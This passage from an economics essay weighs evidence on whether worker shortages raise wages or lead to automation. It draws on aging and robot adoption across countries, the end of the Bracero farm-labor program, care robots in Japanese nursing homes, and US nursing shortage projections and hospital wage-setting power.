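where α is now the share of costs that goes to production tasks. If α is 0.75 and ζ is 0.5, the threshold is about 29 percent, which lies between the two savings above. The table shows what happens when firms automate a tenth of all production tasks and the number of workers stays the same.

| | Wage of $35 | Wage of $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the $30 machine | 15% | 37% |
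| Production workers' wage afterwards | About $34.50 | About $45.30 |
| Change in older workers' pay | About +9% | About +10% |

The same machine slightly lowers the wages of the workers it competes with if their labor is cheap, and slightly raises them if it is expensive. In both cases, most of the gain goes to older workers, because the machine does none of their tasks and firms need more of their work as output grows. Workers who compete with a machine therefore do worst when it barely saves money.

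### Why aging does not lower the wage

The result that most supports the claim is about automation caused by a country's own aging. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that when middle-aged workers become scarcer, their wage rises even after firms respond by buying and inventing more machines. This holds however strongly firms respond, even if every new machine lowers the wage.

Suppose production workers earn $31 an hour, and aging alone would raise that to $35. The higher wage leads firms to automate more, which limits the raise. If the extra machines take $1 off the $35 for every dollar the wage is above $31, the wage settles at $33, which is $2 above the old wage and $2 below $35. If they take off $9 instead of $1, it settles at $31.40. It cannot settle below $31, because firms have no reason to buy the extra machines unless the wage is higher than before.

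The comparison is with the wage before the population aged. In the example, workers would have earned $35 if no new machines had come, so automation took away half of their raise. Whether they lose from automation in this sense depends on the savings, as in the table. If the savings are large enough, the machines can add to the raise. (Several outcomes are then possible for the same population, and the proof covers the lowest and the highest of them.)

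The result also depends on assumptions that do not hold in the earlier cases. Wages in the model always adjust until everyone has a job, so there are no vacancies or unemployment, and "scarce" only means that workers are few and cost more. Employers in the model have no power over wages. In the invented town, the employer set the wage and used machines to cut both jobs and pay, although workers had not become scarcer. The scarcity also has to last. If workers become plentiful again, as they did in England after the Napoleonic Wars, the machines remain. The model also assumes that some production tasks always remain for people, because the cost of inventing machines for the last ones rises too steeply. Models of full automation drop this assumption.

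### Machines invented for other countries

The protection disappears when the machines come from abroad. If Germany or Japan invents a $30 robot because its own workers have become scarce, firms in a country with a stable workforce and a $35 wage can buy it too. Workers in that country never got the raise that led to the invention. They are in the first column of the table, so their wage falls, or some of them lose their jobs if wages do not adjust freely.

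This matters because robot makers export most of what they build. More than 80 percent of the about 381,000 robots installed worldwide in 2017 came from Germany and Japan. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find that faster-aging countries export more robots and obtain more robot patents. An aging gap as large as the one between Germany and the United States goes with twice as many robot exports relative to other industrial exports.

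The United States is aging more slowly than the average rich country, and only one major robot maker has its headquarters there. In American areas where robots spread between 1990 and 2007, the losses in jobs and pay fell mainly on people aged 35 to 54, while people over 65 lost nothing. Acemoglu told MIT News that this difference between countries could explain why workers in South Korea, Japan and Germany have fared better than Americans despite having more robots. The explanation is only a possible one, since these countries also differ in their labor laws, unions and training. If it is right, robots may be filling shortages in those countries while replacing workers in the United States.

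### Evidence from 60 countries

To test the theory, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the growth in industrial robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They measured aging as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55, from 1990 to the United Nations forecast for 2025. They looked that far ahead because a robot lasts about 12 years. Aging alone accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries. When the ratio rises by 10 percentage points, a country adds about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three per thousand over the whole period.

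Causation could run the other way if, for example, young people emigrate from countries where robots take their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birthrates from 1950 to 1984 as an instrumental variable. Past births largely determine how many middle-aged people a country has decades later, and later robot adoption surely did not influence births in the 1950s. The new estimates were slightly larger than the original ones.

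Other checks also fit the theory. Aging between 1950 and 1990 does not predict how many robots a country added later. Aging countries imported more automatic machine tools and welding machines, but not more computers, tractors or vending machines. In the theory, higher wages lead firms to automate, and pay in manufacturing did tend to rise relative to pay elsewhere. The link between aging and robots also holds without South Korea, which aged fastest and added the most robots.

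Some of the evidence is weaker. The comparison of countries leaves out Japan, the best-known aging country, because its robot statistics changed definition in 2000. Within the United States, areas that aged faster were more likely to have a firm that installs industrial robots, but the link is strong only with the birthrate instrument. A simple comparison of areas gives an effect less than a quarter as large. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this difference to young people moving between areas for work. That explanation is reasonable, but the American result still depends on the instrument.

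Once the mix of ages is taken into account, countries with shrinking populations do not adopt more robots than countries with growing ones. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the aging claim, that robots spread where the people who usually do manual production work become scarce relative to older people. It is weak evidence about AI in offices. In the model, aging makes service and support work cheaper, because older people do it, so firms have less reason to automate it. Acemoglu and Restrepo also note that AI can automate a broader set of tasks, on which economists have done little research.

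In the same study, which covers 24 countries between 1995 and 2007, a 10-point rise in aging went with a fall of about 3 percentage points in an industry's labor share. For the same rise in aging, output per worker grew about 16 percent more in the industries best suited to robots than in those least suited. Scarce workers can therefore earn more per hour while a smaller share of what they help produce goes to pay. That is a "premium", but a smaller one than Andreessen's phrase suggests.

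### The end of the Bracero program

The countries in that study aged over decades, while many other things changed. A cleaner test comes from the 1960s, when the United States government removed a large group of workers from one industry almost at once. Under agreements with Mexico that began in 1942, Mexican farm workers called braceros came to American farms on contracts of six weeks to six months, almost half a million a year at the program's height. The Kennedy administration made them more expensive to hire in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964.

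The government wanted to raise pay and create jobs for domestic farm workers, and its supporters thought ending the bracero program would obviously do so. One sociologist told Congress that its vote to extend the program was like "repealing the law of gravity". After the program ended, the Secretary of Labor announced that this had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. He cited a rise in domestic farm employment in three states that had used braceros, but he did not check whether it had also risen elsewhere.

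Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) made that comparison half a century later in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*. They used government archives to compile the number of braceros in each state, which nobody had done before. In 1955, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in each of six states (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas), and about a third on average across the six. They compared these states with those that had few braceros and those that had none.

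If farmers had not changed how they farmed, losing about 30 percent of their workers should have raised farm wages by about 12 percent. If they had bought more of the equipment they already used, wages should have risen by about 3 percent. Actual farm wages rose at about the same rate in the states that lost many braceros as in those that lost few, and somewhat faster in the states that had never had any. The number of domestic seasonal workers did not grow faster in the six states that lost many braceros either. It rose a little there from 1964 to 1966, but it also rose in states without braceros.

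There is little sign that farmers hired Mexicans illegally instead. According to Mexican records, 179,298 braceros left for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 came back. Border Patrol arrests barely rose in the next few years.

### What the farmers did instead

A tomato-harvesting machine had existed since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what each worker could harvest, but few farmers used it. Adoption jumped in California as soon as the braceros were gone, but not in Ohio, which had relied on them very little. Cotton farmers in the affected states also mechanized faster, although machines already picked 78 percent of the national crop by 1964. Sugar-beet growers turned to machines for thinning and weeding.

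An invented example shows how this can leave the wage unchanged. Suppose picking a load of tomatoes by hand takes ten hours, and picking it by machine takes five hours plus $7.50 for the machine. At a wage of $1.50 an hour, either method costs $15, so some farmers use one and some the other. Of 30 loads, they pick 24 by hand and 6 by machine, which takes 270 hours. Then a third of the workers leave. Farmers compete for the rest, and the wage starts to rise. At $1.60, a load picked by hand costs $16 and one picked by machine costs $15.50, so farmers switch to the machine. Once they pick 24 loads by machine and 6 by hand, the 180 remaining hours are enough for all 30 loads, and the wage is back at $1.50.

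Clemens and colleagues prove the same result for a more general model, as long as farmers use both methods before and after the workers leave. Induced automation does not push the wage below its starting point, and in this extreme case it cancels the entire raise.

Farmers had no such machines for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers. Production of all five fell in the affected states relative to the others and stayed lower. Some of the braceros' work was therefore mechanized, and some was no longer done. Domestic workers took over neither part, although state employment offices tried to recruit them.

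### Later reassessments

*Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms* (Kaestner, 2020) argued that the farm data were too poor to detect an effect on wages reliably, and called the conclusion of no effect "tentative at best". *Comment on Kaestner, “Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms”* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2020) replied that Kaestner had not found any gain for American workers either. Both points can be right, because weak data can hide a small gain but are not evidence that one occurred.

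Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"*, repeated the analysis with the original data, then tried a different base year, a newer statistical method and another way of handling missing employment figures. They reproduced the main results and found no compelling reason to doubt them, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that the effect was exactly zero. A wage gain of 12 percent looks very unlikely. A gain of a few percent is harder to exclude, even though the original estimates reject one of 3 percent.

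San studied inventions rather than wages. After 1964, patents rose sharply for crops that had depended heavily on braceros, compared with crops that had not, and remained high for more than fifteen years. The increase was larger for labor-intensive tasks. But farm values fell in the counties that had relied on braceros most, so the new technology did not make up for the loss of workers. These results weaken the argument that a labor shortage is welcome because it leads to automation, since farm owners lost and domestic workers did not measurably gain.

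San also argues that if plentiful labor discourages automation, then AI that displaces workers makes labor cheaper and so weakens the incentive to develop more AI, which would limit unemployment. This argument assumes that the price of machines stays the same. If AI keeps getting cheaper, wages have to keep falling for people to remain the cheaper choice, so workers keep their jobs but earn less.

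### Applying the result to a shortage

Whether a shortage raises pay depends largely on whether employers can already buy a machine that does the work. The tomato harvester was for sale in 1964, so growers' need for workers fell almost as fast as the number of workers. Trucking in 2026 is closer to lettuce, because carriers can buy very few driverless trucks. Federal limits on licenses for foreign drivers have removed workers, as the end of the Bracero program did on farms, and for now carriers have to pay more, move less freight or recruit people. If Aurora and its competitors can eventually sell driverless trucks by the tens of thousands, a later shortage of drivers may do much less to raise pay.

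## Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

In 2024, 29.3 percent of Japan's population was 65 or older, and the working-age population was still shrinking. A shortage of care workers could therefore last for decades, and nursing homes cannot move the work to a younger country. This makes them a favorable case for the claim that machines do work for which there are no workers. Local governments also began to subsidize care robots at different times and on different scales, which helps economists separate the effect of the robots from other differences between homes.

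### Fixed fees and scarce staff

Japan has had public long-term care insurance since 2000. The government sets the price of each service, which is the same at every nursing home. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) explains that homes can compete only through location, convenience and quality, and that most are close to full. Average occupancy is about 97 percent in custodial homes, where most residents stay for the rest of their lives, and 90 percent in skilled nursing facilities, which provide a few months of rehabilitation. By law, all of these homes are nonprofits.

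Managers can set wages, but they can't raise prices or fill many more beds to cover higher pay. In a hypothetical home that spends 65 percent of its revenue on wages, a 10 percent raise would take 6.5 percent of revenue away from food, the building and everything else, unless the government raised the fees.

In 2017, care workers on hourly pay earned an average of 965 yen (about $9.65) an hour, 7 percent above the average minimum wage of 902 yen. But homes paid most of their care workers by the month, an average of 275,627 yen, or about 1,600 yen an hour at 170 hours a month. Pay close to the minimum wage is therefore typical only of the hourly staff, most of whom work part-time.

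Employers in elder care advertise about twice as many jobs per applicant as the average Japanese employer. The work is hard on the body, and in a government survey 14.3 percent of care workers who had quit cited lower back pain. Still, only about 15 percent of nursing homes' care workers leave each year. That is far below the turnover at truckload carriers or Amazon, and roughly the same as among drivers at companies that haul their own goods. Turnover therefore explains little of the difficulty in filling jobs.

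The best-known shortage figures are projections of need, like those for American engineers in the 1960s. The health ministry expected Japan to have 2.15 million care workers in 2025 and to need about 380,000 more. A more recent estimate puts the gap at 570,000 in 2040. Those numbers depend on what the government does about fees and immigration, but the ratio of jobs to applicants measures the current market, and it suggests a real shortage, at least at the pay that the fees allow.

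Regulations require at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Custodial homes have one for every 1.2 residents, and skilled nursing facilities have one for every 1.5. These staffing levels count part-timers as whole people, and the staff have to cover nights and weekends, so the number on duty at any one time is much lower. But the average home is well above the legal minimum, and a home with robots could reduce its staff somewhat without breaking the rule.

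Japan has also begun to admit more foreign care workers, first through agreements with Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines and then, from 2019, through a visa for workers with specified skills. Keeping them is difficult. A substantial share of the foreign nurses who passed the Japanese nursing examination between 2008 and 2019 later left the country because of the language, the workplace culture or the working conditions.

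### What the homes bought

The Japanese government defines a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, makes a decision and acts on it. The most common type in nursing homes in 2017 was the monitoring robot, typically a camera or a bed pad that alerts staff when a resident gets up or falls. About 15 percent of homes had one. Nearly 8 percent had transfer aids, some of them wearable, which help staff lift residents from a bed to a wheelchair. About 5 percent had machines that help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet, and 3 percent had robots that talk to residents or keep them company.

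Japan's 47 regional governments, called prefectures, usually paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Each prefecture set a yearly number of robots to subsidize and gave the money to the first homes that applied. In 2017 they planned to subsidize an average of 0.21 robots per home, or at most 21,000 yen. A 1 percent raise for an average home's regular care workers would cost about 990,000 yen a year, 47 times as much. A separate national fund of 5.3 billion yen in 2016 came to an average of about 430,000 yen for each of the country's roughly 12,200 homes. Subsidizing robots was therefore cheaper than raising pay by even 1 percent, which may partly explain why the government did it.

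### The study of 857 homes

Eggleston and colleagues used a 2017 national survey with a response rate of about 50 percent. Of the 857 nursing homes in their sample, 26 percent had at least one robot, up from 17.6 percent a year earlier. Homes with robots were larger, averaging 48 care workers compared with 40 in the others. They were also more likely to have a personnel manager and to report raising wages to keep staff. Among otherwise similar homes, those with robots had about 6 percent more staff, but it is unclear from this comparison whether the robots were the reason.

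The economists therefore used the subsidy plans as an instrumental variable. If a prefecture planned one more subsidized robot per home, a home there was about 43 percentage points more likely to have a robot. The average plan raised adoption by about 9 percentage points. If the plans affected staffing only through robots, any difference in staffing between generous and less generous prefectures would reflect the robots' effect on homes that bought them because of the subsidy.

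By this method, robots increased a home's total staff by about 26 percent, care workers by 28 percent and nurses by 39 percent. All of the gain was among non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of regular care workers, who have permanent and mostly full-time jobs, fell by an estimated 8 percent, but the margin of error runs from a loss of roughly 27 percent to a gain of 17 percent, so the study doesn't establish whether robots reduced these jobs.

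Managers at homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem, which about a third of managers reported on average. The estimated fall in the share of care workers who left was too uncertain to confirm this. Homes with robots also seem to have hired fewer regular care workers, with yearly hires as a share of regular care staff about 7 percentage points lower. That result is borderline, but it is consistent with robots replacing new hires without any dismissals.

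The size of the staffing gain is hard to reconcile with the homes' budgets. Robots did not measurably speed up revenue growth. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also found that robots reduced the share of revenue spent on wages by 7.7 percentage points. If that share fell from 65 to 57.3 percent while staff numbers rose by 26 percent, pay per employee would be 30 percent lower. This could happen if most of the additional staff worked short hours or if some full-time employees became part-timers. The survey did not ask about hours, and Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that total staff time may not have changed.

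### How much the result depends on the method

The estimates change a great deal depending on which characteristics of the homes the economists account for. The table converts the estimates in the appendix of the 2026 version into exact percentages, so the gain for all care workers is 32 percent instead of 28.

| Homes compared are alike in | All care workers | Regular care workers | Non-regular care workers |
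|---|---|---|---|
| Features of their prefecture | −11% (could be zero) | −25% (could be zero) | +78% |
| The above, plus location, type and owner | −4% (could be zero) | −39% | +155% |
| The above, plus number of residents and their needs | +33% | −17% (could be zero) | +313% |
| The above, plus equipment and management | +32% | −7% (could be zero) | +189% |

Without controlling for residents, robots appear to leave the number of care workers unchanged and to replace regular staff with non-regular staff. With that control, robots appear to create many jobs. Comparing homes with similar residents is reasonable, and a separate survey found no sign that adopting robots changed the mix of residents' needs. But the change in the estimates also means that homes in prefectures with generous plans had fewer residents than otherwise similar homes elsewhere. If the plans were unrelated to everything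 else about the homes, controlling for residents should hardly have changed the result.

Another reason for doubt is that prefectures based their plans on nursing homes' own plans to buy robots, which municipalities collected. A prefecture with many ambitious homes would have planned for more robots, and those homes might have hired more people anyway. Eggleston and colleagues compared the labor markets and populations of prefectures with and without subsidies and found no significant differences. But with only 47 prefectures and about 20 characteristics, this check could easily have missed a real difference. The economists could not repeat the analysis for 2018 because by then so many prefectures offered subsidies that too little variation was left.

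The same economists had earlier reached a different result from the 2017 data. The abstract of a May 2020 talk, Stanford HAI's *The Impact of Robots on Staffing in Nursing Homes* (2020), reported that robots had little effect on overall staffing or wages, but increased the hours of non-regular nurses and the turnover of regular care workers. Eight months later, the 2021 version reported the gain of 26 percent and no longer reported higher turnover. The 2020 abstract does not describe the method in enough detail to show what changed, but its result looks much like the second row of the table.

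The 2021 version also found that robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22 percent. The 2026 version leaves this out of its main results, but its appendix still shows a fall of about 24 percent for nurses on monthly pay. Eggleston and colleagues suspect that monitoring robots reduce the need for night rounds, so nurses work fewer night shifts and lose that pay. In a government survey, 32 percent of workers who had used such robots said they visited residents' rooms less often. Some nurses may welcome fewer night shifts even with lower pay. More than 60 percent of the non-regular nurses and care workers in custodial homes did not want regular jobs. But the survey has no data on night shifts, so it cannot show whether nurses work less or earn less for the same work.

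This doesn't contradict the theory that aging never pushes pay below its earlier level, because the theory is about the price of labor in a whole country, while the survey measures monthly earnings at individual homes. But the remaining workers did not obviously earn the "premium" that Andreessen predicts. The estimates for care workers' pay are also negative, though small and uncertain, and the minimum wage limits how far the lowest pay can fall.

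Eggleston and colleagues published the study in Health Affairs Review in August 2026. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from Eggleston's research center at Stanford, Shorenstein APARC, overstates the evidence. It describes a comparison of staffing trends, but researchers cannot use the survey to track individual homes from year to year. The working paper says only that robots "may not be detrimental to workers".

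### The surveys of 2020 and 2022

Three of the economists also surveyed nursing homes themselves in early 2020 and in 2022, when more homes had robots. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, published in *Labour Economics* in January 2025, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) again found that employment and retention rose along with robots, especially for non-regular care workers and monitoring robots. The study has no instrumental variable, so it shows a correlation but does not prove that robots caused the increases.

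The economists found a much smaller increase this time. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that a 10 percent increase in robots was associated with 0.24 percent more jobs. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3 percent more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. At that rate, a home would add one caregiver or nurse for every six or seven more monitoring robots.

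The gap between 26 percent and these numbers arises partly because the studies measure different effects. The 2017 study compares homes that have any robot with homes that have none, and a home's first sensors may change the night shift more than later ones do. The instrument also captures the effect only on homes that adopted robots because of the subsidies, and those homes may have had the most to gain. But the simple comparison in the 2017 data gave 6 percent, so the larger estimate depends on the instrument. Since the instrument's weaknesses are mostly reasons to doubt that estimate, a gain of a few percent is more believable.

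The evidence on full-time staff is thinner and less favorable. According to *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a commentary on the study by ITIF, a technology policy institute, the number of full-time care workers fell by 3 percent, but ITIF doesn't say how large an increase in robots accompanied that fall. Lee told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced employees and less demand for experienced ones.

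A nursing home can employ more care workers without providing more hours of care. For example, a home with 42 care workers, 29 of them full-time, would lose about one worker if its full-time staff fell by 3 percent. If its total staff still grew by 1.2 people, it must have added about two part-timers. If each part-timer worked half the usual full-time hours, the two would make up for the lost full-timer, and total hours would stay about the same.

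The benefits to residents seem clearer. Bed sores, which develop when staff do not turn bedridden people often enough, fell by 26 percent, and homes used restraints less often. ITIF also reports 7 percent fewer falls at night. Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to move on their own. Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots also had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists.

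The fall in bed sores is some of the best evidence that robots fill a shortage. Residents can get bed sores when nobody turns them in time, so if the robots freed staff to do this, they helped with work that was not being done and replaced no one. But homes that bought robots may also have improved their care in other ways during those two years, which included most of the pandemic, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

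### Where the additional staff come from

Homes with robots may have drawn some of their additional staff from other homes, just as French manufacturers that adopted robots grew at their competitors' expense. Neither Japanese study measures how staffing changed at nearby homes without robots.

The 2017 estimate would imply a large movement of workers. Homes that adopted robots had 87 employees on average, so if robots had increased staff by 26 percent, the average home would have had about 69 without robots. If the 26 percent of all Japanese homes that had robots each gained 18 people, they would have gained about 57,000 in total, or 15 percent of the shortage that the ministry projected for 2025. Elder care already had about twice as many job openings per applicant as the average industry, so it is unclear where so many workers would have come from, except other care providers.

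Some of these workers could have come from outside the workforce. Retired people and parents of young children may accept a few daytime shifts but not a full-time job with night duty. Robots that make night shifts easier to staff and lifting less painful would open the work to more of them. That would increase the labor supply and fit the growth in non-regular jobs. However, the data would show the same pattern if regular employees switched to shorter hours, which would not add any workers.

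Nursing homes seem to use robots alongside foreign workers. In 2017, 21 percent of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14 percent of homes without robots, and 41 percent planned to hire some, compared with 30 percent. The instrumental-variable analysis showed no clear effect of robots on whether homes employed foreign workers or planned to hire them. Homes that are short of staff or have energetic managers probably try both robots and foreign workers.

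### Robots that make work

The anthropologist James Wright objects that care robots often don't save labor. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), Wright spent months in a nursing home near Tokyo that was trying out a lifting machine called Hug, a furry robotic seal called Paro and a small humanoid called Pepper. Staff had to fetch the robots, set them up, clean them, explain them to residents and supervise their use. Care workers soon stopped using Hug because wheeling it from room to room took too long. When Pepper led the exercise class, an employee had to stand beside it and demonstrate the movements.

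Other research gives this objection some support. A government trial in 40 Japanese homes found that with monitoring robots, one employee could sometimes respond to an alert instead of several, but the work took no less time. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites research that about half of the facilities that have bought robotic care equipment do not seem to use it effectively. In Canada, staff interviewed for *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* said that maintenance and troubleshooting added to their routine. Short-staffed units needed the help most but had the least time to learn how to use the robot.

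The need to look after the robots seems unlikely to be the main reason that homes with robots have more staff, though Wright's findings would suggest this if they held everywhere. The employment gain was strongest with monitoring robots, which stay in the bed or on the wall and need little handling, whereas Wright observed machines that staff had to move and supervise. Fewer employees also quit as homes added robots, which would be unlikely if the machines mostly gave them more work.

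Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020. Of these, 72 percent agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress, and 86 percent agreed that wearable transfer robots reduce physical strain. But managers do not lift residents themselves, and those who have bought a robot have a reason to rate it favorably. In the government's survey of workers who had used monitoring robots, 42 percent said the robots reduced their psychological burden.

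By 2026, Eggleston and colleagues were describing care robots as relatively common in Japan. They cite a study that pooled three years of recent data and found that mainly larger providers with other modern equipment, younger staff and someone in charge of personnel had adopted them. The homes that struggle most to find workers may therefore be among the last to get robots. If robots help with recruitment, the staffing gap between large and small homes could widen.

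### Rules that let homes employ fewer people

So far, the homes in these studies have had little reason to use robots to cut staff, because they are nonprofits with no owners to collect the savings and are usually short of people. But when the government revised the insurance fees in 2021, it relaxed the night staffing minimum for custodial homes that put monitoring devices at every bed and gave night staff communication devices such as headsets. A traditional custodial home with 61 to 80 residents may now have the equivalent of 2.4 people on duty at night instead of three, or 72 night shifts over a 30-day month instead of 90.

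The 2024 fee revision went further for some private care homes, a different category from the nonprofits in the two studies. These homes need only 0.9 employees for every three residents, instead of one, if they use technology and can show that it has reduced the burden on staff without harming care. A home with 60 residents can run with the equivalent of 18 full-time caregivers instead of 20. The revision also introduced a monthly supplement for providers that adopt technology and report the results, worth about 1,000 yen per resident at the higher of two rates and about 100 yen at the lower.

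A home that cannot find a nineteenth and twentieth caregiver can use the lower minimum to keep beds open that it would otherwise have to close, so robots fill vacancies. A home that already employs 20 people can use the same rule to leave two posts empty when people quit. The government collects no proof that a home tried to hire before it reduced its staff, so the rule applies equally to both. In the average custodial home, the change to night staffing probably matters more than any change to the three-to-one ratio, because those homes employ far more people than the ratio requires.

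## Hospital nursing: open posts, software and staffing levels

American hospitals have reported nursing shortages almost continuously since the Second World War. Public insurers set many hospital fees, but hospitals have more room than Japanese nursing homes to raise pay when posts stay empty. Higher pay can bring beginners into trucking within months, but not into nursing, because training a registered nurse takes two to four years. But higher pay could bring back some of the hundreds of thousands of trained nurses in the United States who no longer work as nurses.

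### The federal projection

The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) projects in *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) that the United States will be short 267,330 full-time registered nurses in 2028, or 8 percent of the number it needs. It expects the gap to narrow to 108,960, or 3 percent, in 2038. The projected shortage in 2028 is 24 percent in rural areas and 5 percent in metropolitan areas. For licensed practical nurses, who train for about a year and do simpler work, HRSA expects the gap to widen to 30 percent in 2038.

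Much of the projected shortage comes from where nurses live. In 2038, the ten states with the largest percentage shortages would together lack about 209,000 registered nurses. That is almost twice the national gap, so the other states combined would have about 100,000 more than they need. California alone would lack 84,750. Forecasts for a single state are uncertain, however. The California Board of Registered Nursing argues that another state agency's model underestimates future supply because it does not appear to use current figures for nursing students and for nurses arriving from other states and countries.

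Like the 1960s projections for engineers, these are estimates of need. HRSA takes the recent number of nurses per hospital day or nursing home resident and applies it to a larger and older population. As HRSA acknowledges in *HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025), the model does not raise pay when nurses are scarce, so the real gap should turn out smaller than projected.

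The result also depends on how large the country's nursing shortage was at the start. HRSA's *Nursing Model Components* (2024) put it at 196,503 registered nurses in 2022. HRSA treated a hospital vacancy rate of up to 8 percent as normal and anything above that as a shortage. The rate had jumped to 17 percent in 2022, so HRSA assumed that hospitals were short of 9 percent of their nurses. The rate has since fallen to 8.6 percent, according to the American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Shortage factsheet*. By the same rule, hospitals would now be short of 0.6 percent of their nurses.

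HRSA had no good vacancy figures for nursing homes, so it counted the fall in nurses per resident since 2019 as a shortage. A home that cut its nursing staff to save money therefore looks the same in the model as a home that could not find anyone.

Projections of the nursing shortage vary. In March 2024, HRSA (2024) projected a shortage of 350,540 registered nurses in 2026. Hatfield (2026) cites a figure of 263,870 for the same year, a quarter less. A much older federal forecast predicted 800,000 unfilled nursing jobs by 2020, four times the shortage that HRSA later assumed for 2022. Nursing schools could also reduce the shortage. About 193,000 people a year qualify as registered nurses. If schools trained 10 percent more, the extra 19,000 or so a year would cover the 2038 gap in six years, provided they all worked full-time and stayed.

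### Licensed nurses who are not nursing

National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, denies that there is a nurse shortage. It says hospitals are short only of nurses willing to work under the conditions hospitals have created. National Nurses United (2026) calculates that 4.91 million people had an active registered nurse's license in May 2025 and 3.76 million were employed as registered nurses, leaving 1.15 million who were not.

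That overstates the reserve because the government's employment statistics list nurse practitioners, nurse anesthetists and nurse midwives as separate occupations, although they also hold registered nurses' licenses. HRSA expected about 486,000 of them in 2026. Without them, the reserve is about 660,000. In a 2024 survey by the state nursing boards, 88 percent of the nurses were working, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers. That leaves a similar number, roughly 590,000 of the 4.91 million, who were not. The median nurse was 50, and many of those not working have presumably retired and kept their licenses.

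Even 590,000 is more than twice the projected shortage for 2028, so the shortage would disappear if a little under half of these nurses returned to full-time work. The union's argument is weaker than its headline figure suggests, but the size of the reserve does not refute it. The argument depends on how many of these nurses would return, and on what terms.

The share of working nurses who were dissatisfied with their main job nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, to 19.9 percent, according to a federal survey summarized by the American Hospital Association (2024). *National RN shortage to shrink, LPN demand to swell*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 22 percent of nurses in the nursing boards' survey planned to retire within five years and another 18 percent planned to leave for other reasons, mainly stress and burnout.

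Nurses' plans to leave are a poor guide to how many will. The 18 percent who plan to leave over five years average 3.6 percent a year, but HRSA found that only about 1.5 percent of registered nurses under 50 left nursing for good in a year. The two figures cover different age groups, so the comparison is rough. In ASRN's *RN Workforce Rebounds After Steep Pandemic Drop*, researcher David Auerbach says that counting only the nurses who leave, not those who enter, produces "scary sounding headlines".

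### What a raise would bring in

Economists have long suspected that hospitals use their power over wages to pay nurses less than a competitive market would, and that they leave some posts vacant rather than raise pay. *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs 2010) offers an unusually good test of this.

Until 1991 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, paid nurses on a national scale with small local adjustments. In San Francisco its starting pay was $14.00 an hour, while other hospitals averaged $16.30. In Milwaukee it paid slightly more than other local hospitals. Then Congress tied each VA hospital's pay to local rates, and about two-thirds of the hospitals had to raise it immediately. Congress also gave them money to hire, and nearly all had fewer nurses than they were supposed to have, so they could employ any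 nurse the higher pay attracted.

Staiger and colleagues estimate that a hospital that raises its pay by 1 percent relative to its neighbors gets only about 0.1 percent more nurses in the short run. Other hospitals changed their pay in response to the VA's pay changes, especially those within 15 miles of a VA hospital, as one would expect if hospitals set wages based partly on what their nearest rivals pay.

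The estimate is far lower than earlier ones. *Monopsony Power in the Market for Nurses* (Sullivan 1989) found a response of about 1.3 percent after one year and 3.8 percent after three. A study of California that used nearly the same method found at least 29 percent, which would leave hospitals almost no power over wages. Staiger and colleagues argue that the older figures are too high because a new Medicare payment system was leading hospitals to shorten patients' stays at the time. Their own figure may be too low because they had data only on starting pay. The VA raised starting pay more than the pay of experienced nurses, so they probably overstate the raise.

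These percentages matter because a hospital has to raise every nurse's pay to attract one more. The *RN Labor Market Update* from NSI Nursing Solutions, a firm that recruits nurses for hospitals, puts the cost of a staff nurse at $112,000 a year with benefits, or about $54 an hour. If 1 percent more pay brings in e percent more nurses, an additional staff nurse costs the hospital 54 × (1 + 1/e) dollars an hour.

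| Response to a 1 percent raise | Source of the estimate | Cost of one more staff nurse per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | Staiger and colleagues, short run | $594 |
| 1.3 percent | Sullivan, after one year | About $97 |
| 2 percent | Median employer in the review by Caldwell and colleagues | $81 |
| 3.8 percent | Sullivan, after three years | $68 |

The alternative is a travel nurse, whom an agency supplies on a short contract for an average fee of $90 an hour. NSI concludes that a hospital saves almost $75,000 a year by hiring a staff nurse instead. That figure leaves out the cost of raising everyone else's pay. With that cost included, the travel nurse is cheaper whenever a 1 percent raise brings in less than 1.5 percent more nurses. Like the $40 machine in the invented town, a travel nurse does the work without raising anyone else's pay. Hospitals also have other reasons to use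 travel nurses, since NSI reports that replacing an experienced nurse takes 86 days on average. Software that saves nurses' time also lets a hospital get more work done without raising pay.

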